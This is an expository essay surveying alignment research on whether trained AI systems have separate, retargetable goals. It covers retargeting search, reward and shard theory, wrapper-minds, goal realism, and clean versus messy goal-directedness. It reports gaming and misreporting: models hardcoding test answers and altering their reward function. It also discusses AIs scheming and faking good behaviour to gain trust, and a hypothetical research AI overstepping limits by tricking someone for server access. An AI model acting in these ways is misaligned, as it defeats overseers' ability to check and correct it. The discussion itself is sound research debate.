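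The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that training produces a retargetable search, for the reasons above. The second is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many different minds learning in the same environment arrive at much the same concepts. If that hypothesis is right, the system might already have a concept of human values, of what its user intends, or of corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction).

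Wentworth expects that engineers would probably have to build the target from several of the system's concepts, since it may not have a single concept that fits. They would also have to set the target repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming, so that the system did not become capable before they had corrected a bad goal. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values".

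He claims that the proposal would completely remove the inner alignment problem, that of making a system's actual goal match the one its developers trained it for. It would still leave outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. He does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous and the target might lose its meaning as the system's concepts changed.

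Wentworth accepts that either assumption could fail, but offers two consolations. Other safety proposals also depend on interpretability and would suffer if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. And if dangerous intelligence needs a retargetable search, a system without one would be less dangerous. The second consolation is worth little if a large collection of heuristics can be dangerous without a general search, because engineers would then have no goal to replace.

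Part of the proposal could be useful even if the third step proved impossible. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggested that developers who could find the search and read its target could restart training whenever they saw an unwanted one. Another pointed out that the idea also applies to systems whose programmers build in a general-purpose search. The compression argument is unnecessary for those systems, but the programmers would still have to choose a target and find the concepts that express it.

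### Shah's objections and Wentworth's replies

The most detailed challenge in those comments came from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. He agreed that retargeting was a good baseline for comparing other proposals, but he thought the systems people care about would probably not contain a retargetable search. The assumption that they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and he found the arguments for it fairly weak. He also preferred methods that can use partial knowledge. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one might point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, which could help a human judge even if nobody could find the opponent's planner.

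His main argument was about efficiency. A model that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, and choose the best. Most of its skill would then lie in whatever produced the shortlist, and changing the rule for choosing from it might achieve little. For example, if all ten plans are ways to win a chess game, a model whose goal was changed to losing would have no good plan to choose.

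Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be equating search with trying out plans by brute force, and mentioned A*. Shah said he had A* in mind too. Its heuristics are specific to a setting and a goal, and he expected a more powerful system's heuristics to be much more specialised than today's. An engineer who changed the goal would also have to replace the heuristic, and it was unclear how. Wentworth answered that problem relaxation generates a heuristic for each new goal automatically.

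That works well in a maze, where removing the walls leaves an easy problem. It is less clear which constraints a planner should drop to judge a chess position or a scientific project, and neither of them gave an example that difficult.

Shah then distinguished two designs that "search" might refer to. In the first, the whole agent is a single search for a single goal. He saw no reason for its heuristics to be general, because training would make it more efficient by filling it with shortcuts for that goal. In the second, the agent uses a search routine as a tool, and another part of the agent decides which problems to give it. Retargeting the tool would then leave the part that picks the goals unchanged.

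Wentworth said he had roughly the second design in mind, but with much of the choice of subgoals happening inside the search, which calls itself on smaller problems. Engineers should retarget only the "outermost call". On the drive to Seattle, the outermost call has Seattle as its goal and an inner call has Sacramento. Overwriting "Sacramento" would disrupt one leg of the trip, while overwriting "Seattle" would change the destination and still let the planner choose its own stops along the new route.

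Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly be built this way and that his efficiency argument did not clearly apply to it. He had not been thinking about a search that calls itself. He still expected real systems to be tuned much more closely to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role.

One of his questions did not get a full answer. If engineers could replace whatever sets the search's targets with a fixed concept of human values, why wouldn't training already have put a fixed concept of reward there? Wentworth's reply explains why the planner has to accept many goals, but not what supplies the goal of the outermost call or whether that goal stays the same over time. An agent could have an excellent general planner and a large, untidy collection of habits that determine what the planner is used for. The planner would be retargetable, but the agent would have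 no short final goal.

They also disagreed about whether an engineer who could read and edit a person's brain could easily retarget that person's search. Shah doubted it, while Wentworth thought it possible and pointed to the variety of jobs that people take on. Wentworth conceded that most people act mostly from stored habits and make little use of their general planner. He said that someone whose planner had a single fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly and be very different from a normal human.

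### Stockfish and the pawns

Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* applied the idea to Stockfish. Its search would work for any goal, but much of its speed comes from heuristics that estimate whether a move helps to win. If its goal were to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, those heuristics would be useless, and it would probably have to recompute its endgame tables.

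Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so every game scores eight. "Have as many pawns as possible after forty moves" makes the commenter's point better. The rules of chess and the procedure for looking ahead would carry over to this new goal, but the network that judges positions would not, because a position that is excellent for winning can be terrible for keeping pawns.

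Changing Stockfish's goal, like changing the goal of the endgame tables, adds little description length but takes a lot of computing time. The new goal would take effect immediately, but Stockfish would play badly until it had built new heuristics.

The commenter concluded from this that, for a fixed amount of computing, the best methods for most tasks will be specialised, and that their advantage may be enormous. Sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order takes time that grows exponentially with the list's length, whereas the time a well-designed method takes grows only slightly faster than the length. But random shuffling is a very weak stand-in for general-purpose search. A* with a relaxed heuristic also works for many goals and is far less wasteful.

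Wentworth largely accepted that specialised methods would be faster at most tasks. But he argued that systems made of them would not be AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do most of what people can do), and that AGIs would pose most of the extreme risk. The commenter replied that being general doesn't mean being equally good at everything. People are general, but they find some goals much harder to pursue than others, and they build specialised tools for the work they care about. A general AI would probably do the same. If engineers then retargeted it to human values, it might lose out to rivals that had kept their original goals and the heuristics suited to them.

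A third participant was less worried, because developers with such good interpretability tools could probably retarget all the systems that mattered, and those systems would pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. By this stage, the disagreement was mostly about how fierce the competition between AI systems would be. Both participants assumed that a retargeted system would pursue its new goal, but they disagreed about how well.

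### Wentworth's plan since 2022

Wentworth has kept retargeting in his plans. In *The Plan* (2023), his "median happy trajectory" is to understand agency and abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and then retarget the search. The 2025 version, posted on 31 December, ends the same way. He calls this a median plan among many possible ones and says he concentrates on obstacles that most of them share.

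Of the obstacles, he has worked most on natural abstraction, the first of his two assumptions. By the end of 2025 he thought that he and his collaborators had a first mathematical foothold on it, and he described the search for the next one as wide open. The 2025 post gives no new argument that training will produce a general-purpose search, though his plan shows that he still takes the possibility seriously.

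In the comments on that post, one commenter discussing the search assumption called retargeting a mind to human values nonsensical, because a mind's values are spread through its habits, principles and ways of understanding things. The commenter accepted that, with perhaps a century of research, someone might be able to edit a person's brain so that she worked on a chosen mathematical problem for ten minutes. But this would not show that her mind has a place where an engineer could write a new ultimate goal, because her ordinary values would take over again after the ten minutes.

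Another commenter defended the idea by pointing out that if you imagine having completely different goals, you can plan for them almost as well as for your own. Over short periods, your ability to plan does not seem to depend on which goals you have. An edit that started this kind of thinking and kept it going forever would redirect a great deal of planning ability. The commenter also repeated Wentworth's point that an agent that solves problems by splitting them up must be able to redirect its own planning all the time.

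The sceptic replied by imagining a clever person who spends fifty years alone on an island with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a small edit at the start could make her spend much of that time on one difficult problem in number theory. Sooner or later she would wonder why she was working on it. An engineer could not simply remove her capacity to ask this, because she has to keep asking which questions are worth pursuing to make progress, and the same habit would lead her to question the whole project. After several hours of thought, the sceptic had not found an edit that would work, but had become somewhat more hopeful that one might exist for a well-defined research problem.

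## The case that trained systems have no separate goal

The commenter who doubted that editing a person's brain could give her a new ultimate goal thought that a mind's values are spread through its habits and principles. Other writers think that trained networks are similar, but their arguments lead to three different conclusions. A network might have a target without doing any searching, as a thermostat does. It might have many goals that matter at different times. Or there might be no fact about its goal beyond how people choose to describe its behaviour.

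### Search on a fixed computing budget

Ivan Vendrov's 2022 argument is about computing costs. He accepts that a search with a simple objective is often the shortest program for a hard task. Programmers like such programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. But he thinks training works under different conditions.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes to the parameters of a network whose size and shape are fixed. Vendrov imagines a network that can take at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training finds parameters that give good approximate answers within those limits. There is little advantage in a shorter program that leaves parameters unused, and the network can't run a program that needs more steps.

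Vendrov defines "search" as a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one. In his network, the candidates share 5 billion operations. If the network compares 100 plans, it has 50 million operations to produce and evaluate each one. A network that produces a single answer can use all 5 billion on that answer. Vendrov concludes that search would usually do worse. Gradient descent favours short programs too weakly, if at all, to offset this disadvantage. He thinks it favours parameters with a small norm, which roughly means small numbers, and a network full of small numbers can be as long as any other.

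He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. If the walls move every time, learned shortcuts may do little better than exploring the possible routes. Searching then has little or no disadvantage, so even a mild preference for simplicity could be decisive. Researchers have also used mazes to look for a goal inside a trained network.

People are the standard example of planners produced by selection. Vendrov replies that everything evolution passed on had to fit into a genome, which favours compact designs. Current networks have no such bottleneck, although future training methods might bring one back, for example if networks had to be sent over slow connections.

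*Searching for Search*, written at the AI company Conjecture, adds a difficulty specific to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Information passes through a transformer's layers once, in order, so a search that judges positions at ten successive stages needs ten copies of the judging routine, and training has to produce each copy separately. An ordinary program would store the routine once and call it ten times, which is much of why a search can be so short. Search therefore loses some of this advantage in a transformer, even if length is all that counts. But this limit applies only within a single pass, and a language model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for each word or part of a word, so it can use one routine hundreds of times.

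A commenter on Vendrov's post replied with a version of Wentworth's counting argument, that training should tend to find simple behaviours because more parameter settings produce them. Vendrov answered that even if each simple behaviour has more settings than each complex one, training may still be unlikely to find a simple one, because complex behaviours may far outnumber simple ones.

Suppose 2^900 of a network's settings produce one simple behaviour, and only 2^800 produce each complex behaviour. If 2^150 complex behaviours perform equally well, 2^950 settings produce one of them, and a random choice would land on the simple behaviour about once in 2^50 tries. The counting argument would work better if many of those complex behaviours were similar enough to count as one. Neither of them estimated how many settings would produce a search in a realistic network.

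The commenter also pointed out that the short description would cover the whole agent, including its planner, so a preference for short descriptions need not produce a goal that people would find simple. Wentworth himself replied to Vendrov with his account of reusable heuristics and of planners that call themselves on smaller problems.

If Vendrov is right that most trained networks do no explicit search, they could still have goals. He says his argument does not cover control, in which a system compares the present state with a stored target and acts to reduce the difference. A network might contain several layers of such controllers. An engineer could then look for the target and change it, like turning the dial on a thermostat, even though the network would have no general-purpose search to retarget.

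Vendrov also questions whether short programs are easier to check. One of his examples is the rule that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps, but starting from 27 it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The rule is easy to read, but reading it does not reveal this difference. He speculates that a large network of heuristics might behave more predictably in unfamiliar situations than a search for a simple objective.

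### Answers worked out in advance

A network that doesn't search can still benefit from earlier optimization, and researchers call this amortised optimization. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network is a clear example because it approximates in one pass the evaluations that Stockfish computed by searching.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that this kind of learning ties a system to its task. To be ready for any goal, a system has to keep information that is useless for its present one and give up shortcuts that suit its actual task, including stored responses to recurring patterns. Millidge connects this with the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no method outperforms the rest when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that we should neither expect full separation between a goal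 and the machinery that serves it by default nor treat it as an ideal.

In the ten-by-ten maze, storing arrows for all hundred possible targets takes 20,000 bits, and an agent whose target never moves will use only 200 of them. A planner would save most of that space, but the agent would then need time to work out its route.

Millidge objects only to full separation, so a system could still keep some of its skills general. A system can also combine stored past results with search, as the strongest chess programs do.

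Belrose and Pope add that engineers generally get better results from training a whole network for a task than from assembling separately trained parts. This is a good reason not to assemble an agent from such parts, but it is weaker evidence about what forms during training, because a network trained as a whole could still develop separate parts.

If this account is right, a goal can shape a policy without remaining in the finished system. Stockfish's move scores, which favor winning positions, shaped the chess network's parameters, but no part of the network has to represent winning. Someone who studied those scores to find the network's aim would learn what the network learned to imitate, but not where it fails. For example, it tends to switch between two winning plans and complete neither.

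### What reward does during training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people who expect an agent trained by reinforcement learning to have reward as its goal misunderstand what reward does.

One of the simplest algorithms of the kind he discusses is REINFORCE. An agent in situation s takes action a and receives reward R. The algorithm then changes the network's parameters θ by

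Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Reward appears here only as a multiplier. It determines how much the parameters change, and the network need not receive it as an input at all.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter that sets its chance of picking up a piece of rubbish, currently 20 per cent. If the learning rate α and the reward R are both 1, and the robot uses the standard logistic formula to turn the parameter into a probability, one rewarded pick-up raises the chance to about 36 per cent. The calculation makes the robot more likely to pick up rubbish without requiring it to have a concept of reward.

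In Turner's example, a person presses a button to deliver reward whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as one that grabs any rubbish near the centre of the agent's view. If the agent later learns that the button produces reward, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has strengthened its responses to rubbish. It might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons, and so less rubbish would reach the bin.

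One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors, for example, an agent that sought reward would score the same as one that sought doors or red things. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making them care about that above all else.

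Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to algorithms such as REINFORCE that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world to plan with. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Another objection is that even a simple algorithm like REINFORCE could train a network that learns and plans for itself, and this inner process might aim at reward. The choice of training algorithm therefore does not settle whether the trained system aims at reward.

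Turner later withdrew one of his supporting arguments. In 2022, he expected an agent to acquire other aims before it knew what reward was. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from ordinary reinforcement learning. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often exploit loopholes in their tasks, for example by writing a test's expected answers into their code. Turner counts this as a different behaviour, since a model can do this without wanting reward for its own sake.

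Philosophers face a related problem about people. In slides for a 2026 symposium, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on the idea of reward. Reward should be simple enough to correspond to innate learning signals, but it should also be something a person tries to achieve.

If Turner is right, nobody can find out an agent's goal just by reading its reward function. The agent could still have one simple goal. The cleaning robot, for example, might care only about clean floors because reward led it to.

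### A robot with three influences

The essay on reward belongs to a series, Pope, Turner and colleagues' *Shard Theory* (2022), that does question whether learning produces a single goal. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes human values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Rewarding experiences build up these shards. If a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the experience strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time, she develops a shard that affects her decisions in situations involving friends.

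Suppose training has given the cleaning robot three such influences. Seeing rubbish adds 5 points to approaching it, a battery below 20 per cent adds 8 points to driving to the charger, and a person in the robot's path adds 6 points to waiting. The robot takes the action with the most points.

| Situation | Approach rubbish | Drive to charger | Wait | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in view, battery at 80%, nobody near | 5 | 0 | 0 | Approaches the cup |
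| Cup in view, battery at 80%, person in the way | 5 | 0 | 6 | Waits |
| Cup in view, battery at 15%, nobody near | 5 | 8 | 0 | Drives to the charger |
| Cup in view, battery at 15%, person in the way | 5 | 8 | 6 | Drives to the charger, into the person |
| Cup behind a closed door, battery at 80%, nobody near | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

"Collect rubbish, stay charged and don't bump into people" is a fair list of this robot's goals. But it omits how strong each influence is, so it can't be used to predict the collision in the fourth row. It also omits what triggers each influence. A robot that wanted a clean building would open the door to get the cup, but this one ignores rubbish it can't see, even if its map shows where the rubbish is. The list could include the triggers and strengths, but in this robot they are the policy, so describing its goals would take as long as describing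 its policy.

A more sophisticated robot might respond to the thought of rubbish in the next room and plan a way to reach it. Shard theory is compatible with such planning, provided no single goal directs it in every situation. An engineer might find a retargetable planner in such an agent and still have to deal with all the influences that determine its targets. Wentworth's exchange with Shah left this possibility open.

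One reply in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes an agent as having a continuous distribution of possible values rather than a countable set of goals. The distribution varies with the situation and changes with experience. On this view, neither a person nor an AI has a hidden set of "true" values. Two agents' values can overlap to varying degrees, so an AI that learned human values imperfectly could still protect much of what people care about.

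The theory began as an account of people, and psychology supports it only in part. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences that may make values depend less on the situation. For example, someone who adopts honesty as a principle may start telling the truth in situations where honesty has never brought her any reward.

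Shard theory is also compatible with a single goal. *Broad picture of human values* uses it to explain how people's behaviour and stated preferences could change while a single underlying utility function stayed the same.

### Goals that thinking cannot change

If people can be intelligent without a fixed ultimate goal, perhaps AI systems can too. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) calls an agent a "wrapper-mind" if all its abilities serve one ultimate goal that its own thinking cannot revise. The goal is like a wrapper around the rest of the mind.

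Human values, by contrast, change as people learn. nostalgebraist describes a child who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses (a topic in physics) at thirty. A wrapper-mind would have all the thirty-year-old's abilities and more, but would use them forever to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It could understand that the idea was confused, but this would give it no reason to want anything else.

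A factored agent's goal is separate from everything else the agent knows, so an engineer may be able to read or replace it. The separation is also dangerous, because the agent's knowledge can't correct the goal. A person might therefore have good reason to prefer an agent whose goals were harder to find but could improve through argument.

Existing minds provide evidence that intelligence doesn't require a separate goal. People don't have one, and nostalgebraist says that, as far as anyone can tell, trained networks generally don't either. The exceptions are systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose designers placed its network inside a search, though the network plays well even without the search. These examples show that considerable ability is possible without a fixed goal. They don't show that greater ability is possible without one, and several readers argued that agents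 with changeable goals would eventually fix them in place.

Other readers questioned whether the difference was as clear or as reassuring as the essay suggested. Donald Hobson pointed out that an AI's goals could change for absurd reasons. A machine might make paperclips until it saw a walrus wearing a hat, and then switch to staples. Very few possible changes of goal resemble a person being persuaded by a good argument. Another reader, Darcey, imagined a machine with a fixed instruction to make paperclips and to learn from people what a paperclip is, so that what it tries to make changes as it learns.

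Charlie Steiner observed that any pattern of change could be written into a fixed goal. This is true, just as a reward function can always reproduce a policy if it takes the agent's whole history into account. But a goal that listed every way an agent's values might develop could be as long as the policy, in which case checking the goal instead of the policy would have little advantage.

### Whether there is a fact about the goal

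Belrose and Pope make the most radical claim, that an AI has no true underlying goal to discover. Their essay is about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that some discussions of scheming treat an AI as having a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", which would immediately start to serve any goal put in the slot.

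Belrose and Pope call the view that goals explain behaviour in this basic way "goal realism". They favour "goal reductionism", the idea that talk of goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to sum them up as a goal.

They argue that a stored objective can be a poor guide to behavior even in a system that has one. In their example, a hospital planning system uses a language model to propose N plans for an operation. A trained classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Part of the system therefore represents the goal "avoid lawsuits", but its behavior depends just as much on which plans the language model proposes. With a very large N, they expect the system to choose plans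 that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never perform the surgery.

Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is a plan of this kind and that the classifier prefers it to every sensible plan. With ten proposals, the chance that at least one is of this kind is about 0.1 per cent, so the system almost always recommends a normal operation. With 100,000 proposals, the chance is over 99.99 per cent. The objective is the same in both cases, so a person could not tell from the objective alone whether the patient would get an operation.

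A realist could answer that the system does have a goal, but people have mislabeled it. On this view, the goal is a low score from the classifier, and the system achieves it more fully as N increases. This reply is reasonable, but it does little to help anyone who wants to check goals, because an exact statement of this one would have to include the whole classifier.

Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, and in its natural surroundings small black dots are usually flies. Fodor asked whether the frog aims at flies or at black dots. He concluded that natural selection could not have settled the question, since both aims would have fed the frog equally well, and he treated this as a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, reject Fodor's assumption that the frog must have an inner goal with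 a precise content.

Some such questions can be answered by observing the system outside its usual surroundings. An experimenter can show the frog a black dot that is not a fly. Langosco and colleagues did something similar with a video-game agent trained to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still went right. According to a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, varying the coin's position in a couple of per cent of training episodes corrected this. Observing the agent in new levels thus answered a question that its behaviour in training had left open. A reductionist can accept this, because the answer still came from behaviour.

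In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in at least one possible scenario. Even if true, this doesn't settle whether an agent stores its goal separately. A thermostat has a dial that sets its target temperature, whichever philosophical theory of goals is correct. The case against separate storage has to rest on what training tends to produce, and here they rely mainly on Millidge's point that storing a goal separately is inefficient.

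If goal reductionism is correct, checking a system's goal instead of its policy loses most of its value. A statement of the goal would only summarise behaviour that people had already seen or could predict, so it would give them no independent way to find out what the system would do in other situations.

Belrose later explained that the attack on goal realism was a fallback. They mainly objected to treating possible goals as equally likely merely because there are many of them. If that objection succeeds, the argument for scheming fails whether or not goals are real.

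The essay's readers continued to disagree about the goal slot. One replied that a preference for compact solutions could lead networks to develop general-purpose search, just as it could lead them to generalise beyond their training examples. The same reader found a good deal of philosophical confusion in the attack on goal realism, but thought its overall point was probably mostly true of language models and false of people.

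## The case that goals separate out and simplify by degrees

People can plan for almost any task but act largely from habit, so they don't clearly support either side of the dispute over goal slots. Some writers conclude that an agent's goal can be separate from the rest of it to varying degrees. Others expect a capable agent to start as a collection of heuristics and later acquire a separate goal, which may then become simpler.

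### Clean and messy goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls goal-directedness "clean" if the agent's workings divide into a goal and an engine for pursuing it. The engine includes the planner and the world model, so a perfectly clean agent is a factored agent. Goal-directedness is "messy" if it comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger. In a messy agent, it is hard to say which parts are final goals and which are subgoals, beliefs or skills.

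Carlsmith says he is not fully clear about this distinction, since even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals of their own. He compares it to the difference between flexible and "sphexish" behaviour, a word that comes from the digger wasp *Sphex*. In a well-known story, the wasp inspects its burrow again every time an experimenter moves its prey. Sphexishness comes in degrees, and he suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. For example, someone who plans well for an unfamiliar task may still not want a biscuit until she walks past the jar.

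Like Hubinger and colleagues, Carlsmith expects variety to favour planning and time pressure to favour heuristics. A bond trader with good rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even if those rules would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Every real agent has limited computing power and experience, so he thinks AIs around human level, and even somewhat above it, will plausibly remain messy to some extent.

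An agent is harder to retarget when its goals are entangled with its abilities. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal-rights advocate who plans to give his wages to animal charities, and Fred loves the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob would handle the animals more gently and be distracted by his horror. Bob's compassion is part of his goals, but it also affects how well he can work. Giving an agent like Bob a new goal would not be enough to redirect all his abilities, because his habits of attention and his tastes would have to change too.

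Carlsmith considers whether AIs, like people, might perform better at tasks they care about for their own sake, but calls the argument speculative and gives it little weight. Spies and people who work only for the money show that this effect can be small.

If separation is a matter of degree, it would help to measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from a system's internal states, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, two researchers could disagree about which of two agents is more goal-directed without either being wrong. Researchers can still answer a narrower question by measuring how often an agent pursues a new target after an engineer overwrites its stored one.

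### Planning in some contexts and not in others

An agent might also have a clean goal in one kind of situation and none in another. Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott, in the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism* (2024), discuss an AI that can carry out a six-month machine learning research project, which requires setting an objective, dividing it into parts, testing ideas and revising plans. They ask what it would do if it ran short of computing power and found processors on a server it had no permission to use. Would it try to get access, if necessary by tricking someone into giving it a password?

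MacDermott thinks that an AI that learned from human research could combine human tactics in new ways and still never consider a tactic far outside that repertoire. It might understand very well how to break into a server but not use that knowledge when planning. The same AI could choose chess moves by looking ahead and choose jokes by repeating ones it had heard.

Gillen describes a spectrum of agents, from a program that replays a memorised sequence of actions to one that works backwards from a target outcome before every action. Agents in between store increasingly abstract patterns, which apply to more situations. One such pattern is to notice that you lack some knowledge, obtain it and use it in your plan. Research requires this constantly, so Gillen argues that an AI capable of original research must have learned it in thousands of contexts and could apply it in most others. He says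 that any truly novel six-month project would contain more than ten steps that differed more from the AI's training data than an attempt to get more processors would. He concedes that "differed" is not well defined here. MacDermott had no immediate refutation.

MacDermott gave an example of knowledge that an agent can use in only one direction. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It could more easily plan a trick on Cruise that required knowing his mother's name than a trick on Pfeiffer that required knowing her son's. Gillen replied that although some facts are harder to retrieve than others, the methods of searching for them are general. Someone who can't remember a fact can search for it by thinking of many related things, whatever the fact is.

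They also disagreed about habits that are not part of any goal. MacDermott imagined training the research AI never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning. He expected the AI to find ways around the rule, but also to consider different ideas because of it. For example, it might neglect a technique called "graph aggregation" because of its name. The rule would affect its research without becoming one of its goals. Gillen agreed that training can produce such habits, but he expected the AI's planning to override many of them. If it noticed that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas, it could deliberately try to have more of them.

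If Gillen is right, we can predict much of what the AI will do from the goal "finish the project", even in unfamiliar situations. On MacDermott's view, an accurate prediction also requires a list of the situations in which the AI plans and the habits that restrict its choices, and that list might be much longer than the goal. Even Gillen, though, describes the kind of AI he has in mind as a "hacky mess like a human" that gets things done anyway, rather than a neatly factored agent.

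Neither had experimental evidence about such an AI. MacDermott suggested a smaller-scale test that would teach a network a complicated algorithm, train it to respond to one special input in a fixed way, and then look inside to see whether the network has modified the algorithm or bypassed it.

### How heuristics might give way to a goal

Thane Ruthenis thinks a bundle of heuristics is a stage in an agent's development. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022) is his reply to critics of the idea that advanced agents will devote all their abilities to one ultimate goal. He accepts that shards form, but argues that training pushes agents towards an explicit goal.

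Ruthenis argues that heuristics which work well in familiar surroundings serve the aim of training only approximately, so varied enough training will include a situation in which they fail. In the comments, he gives the example of an agent that learns to win boat races. It might then have to race in three dimensions, design the fastest boat, or train the best pilot. Its steering habits would be useless for most of these tasks, but an agent that could work out what winning meant in each case would do well. Training might also remove competing goals. When the agent has barely enough resources to win, using any of them for something else makes it lose, and training then corrects it.

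A critic in the comments replied that an agent with some other goal would win just as often if it understood what the training rewarded and had a reason to do it. More varied training might therefore improve the agent's world model and leave its goal unchanged. The critic also doubted that the agent would have a single goal. An agent in a varied world needs a way to produce new heuristics, but its existing heuristics could use that ability when needed without the ability ever controlling them.

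The critic also pointed out that an agent's behaviour affects what it learns, so variety can't correct a habit that keeps the agent from the experiences that would correct it. For example, a boat that happens to score points early on by circling in a lagoon may keep circling, and then it rarely experiences the reward for finishing a race.

Ruthenis made large concessions about structure. He said that a fixed goal, or something that emerges from the shards themselves, could generate an agent's heuristics, but that he expected something more convoluted than either. The original essay already says that training would not produce clean wrapper-minds. His claim is about the direction in which training moves an agent, and he allows that the process may stop halfway, as he thinks it has in people.

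Elsewhere, Ruthenis argues that an agent can give itself explicit goals by studying its own habits. Suppose a man recoils whenever he sees a spider. He accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house without imagining the night in enough detail to think of spiders, and he wakes with one on his nose. If he had noticed his habit and concluded that he wanted to avoid spiders, he could have checked every plan for them, including plans unlike any he had made before.

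The cleaning robot that ignored the cup behind the closed door could similarly work out that its habits tend to produce clean floors, and adopt clean floors as its goal. It would then open the door. A short statement of that goal would replace a list of triggers and predict the robot's behaviour in rooms it had never entered.

Ruthenis expects reflective agents to go further and combine their goals. A kind person who starts with separate rules against killing and in favour of cheering people up might merge them into utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most welfare. His critic replied that this is rare even among philosophically minded people, and that many who adopt utilitarianism still make nearly all their decisions from the same habits as before.

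The critic also thought that a stated goal cannot motivate an agent by itself. A man with no aversion to spiders could check a plan, notice that it involved spiders and carry on regardless. On this view, the habit still produces the behavior, and the explicit goal only describes the habit. Ruthenis replied that the planner learns to prompt itself, without waiting for the habit to react. The disagreement depends on whether an agent has a planner distinct from its heuristics, which Ruthenis assumes and the critic denies.

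Even on Ruthenis's account, the goal may have to come late. In *Value Formation*, he considers connecting a general-purpose search to the training objective from the beginning, which is the obvious design but requires a world model that already contains the concepts used to express the objective. A network can't search for ways to win a race, for example, until it has the concept of a race.

### From compressed knowledge to the simplest goals

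None of this implies that a separate goal would be especially simple. In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that goals become simpler as agents become more intelligent. He described it as an attempt to put some of Yudkowsky's ideas into his own terms, and did not claim that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would. Its conclusion is that very intelligent AIs might become "squiggle-maximizers", which try to fill the universe with some tiny pattern that means nothing to people.

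The argument begins with the premise that intelligence requires compressed representations. An intelligent agent discovers patterns and uses them. If it recognises a cat in a picture, it can store "cat" and a few details instead of every pixel. Scientific laws compress large bodies of data in the same way. Ngo says the premise doesn't depend on how the agent is trained.

For the next premise, Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those an agent can evaluate by adding up the scores of many separate parts. If ten features can each be present or absent, for example, scoring each feature separately takes ten numbers, while giving every combination its own score takes 1,024. Ngo also suggests that simple goals have a broad scope. The goal "as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room, which has many awkward cases. A limit drawn from physics, such as the region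 of the universe that the agent could ever affect, may be easier to state. He calls these arguments vague and speculative.

The final premise is that goals, which are also representations, will keep moving towards the simplest goals. Training might prevent this by penalising bad behaviour. But an AI that behaved well only to gain people's trust could behave the same way with many different goals. Its goal could then become simpler without any change in behaviour that training could penalise.

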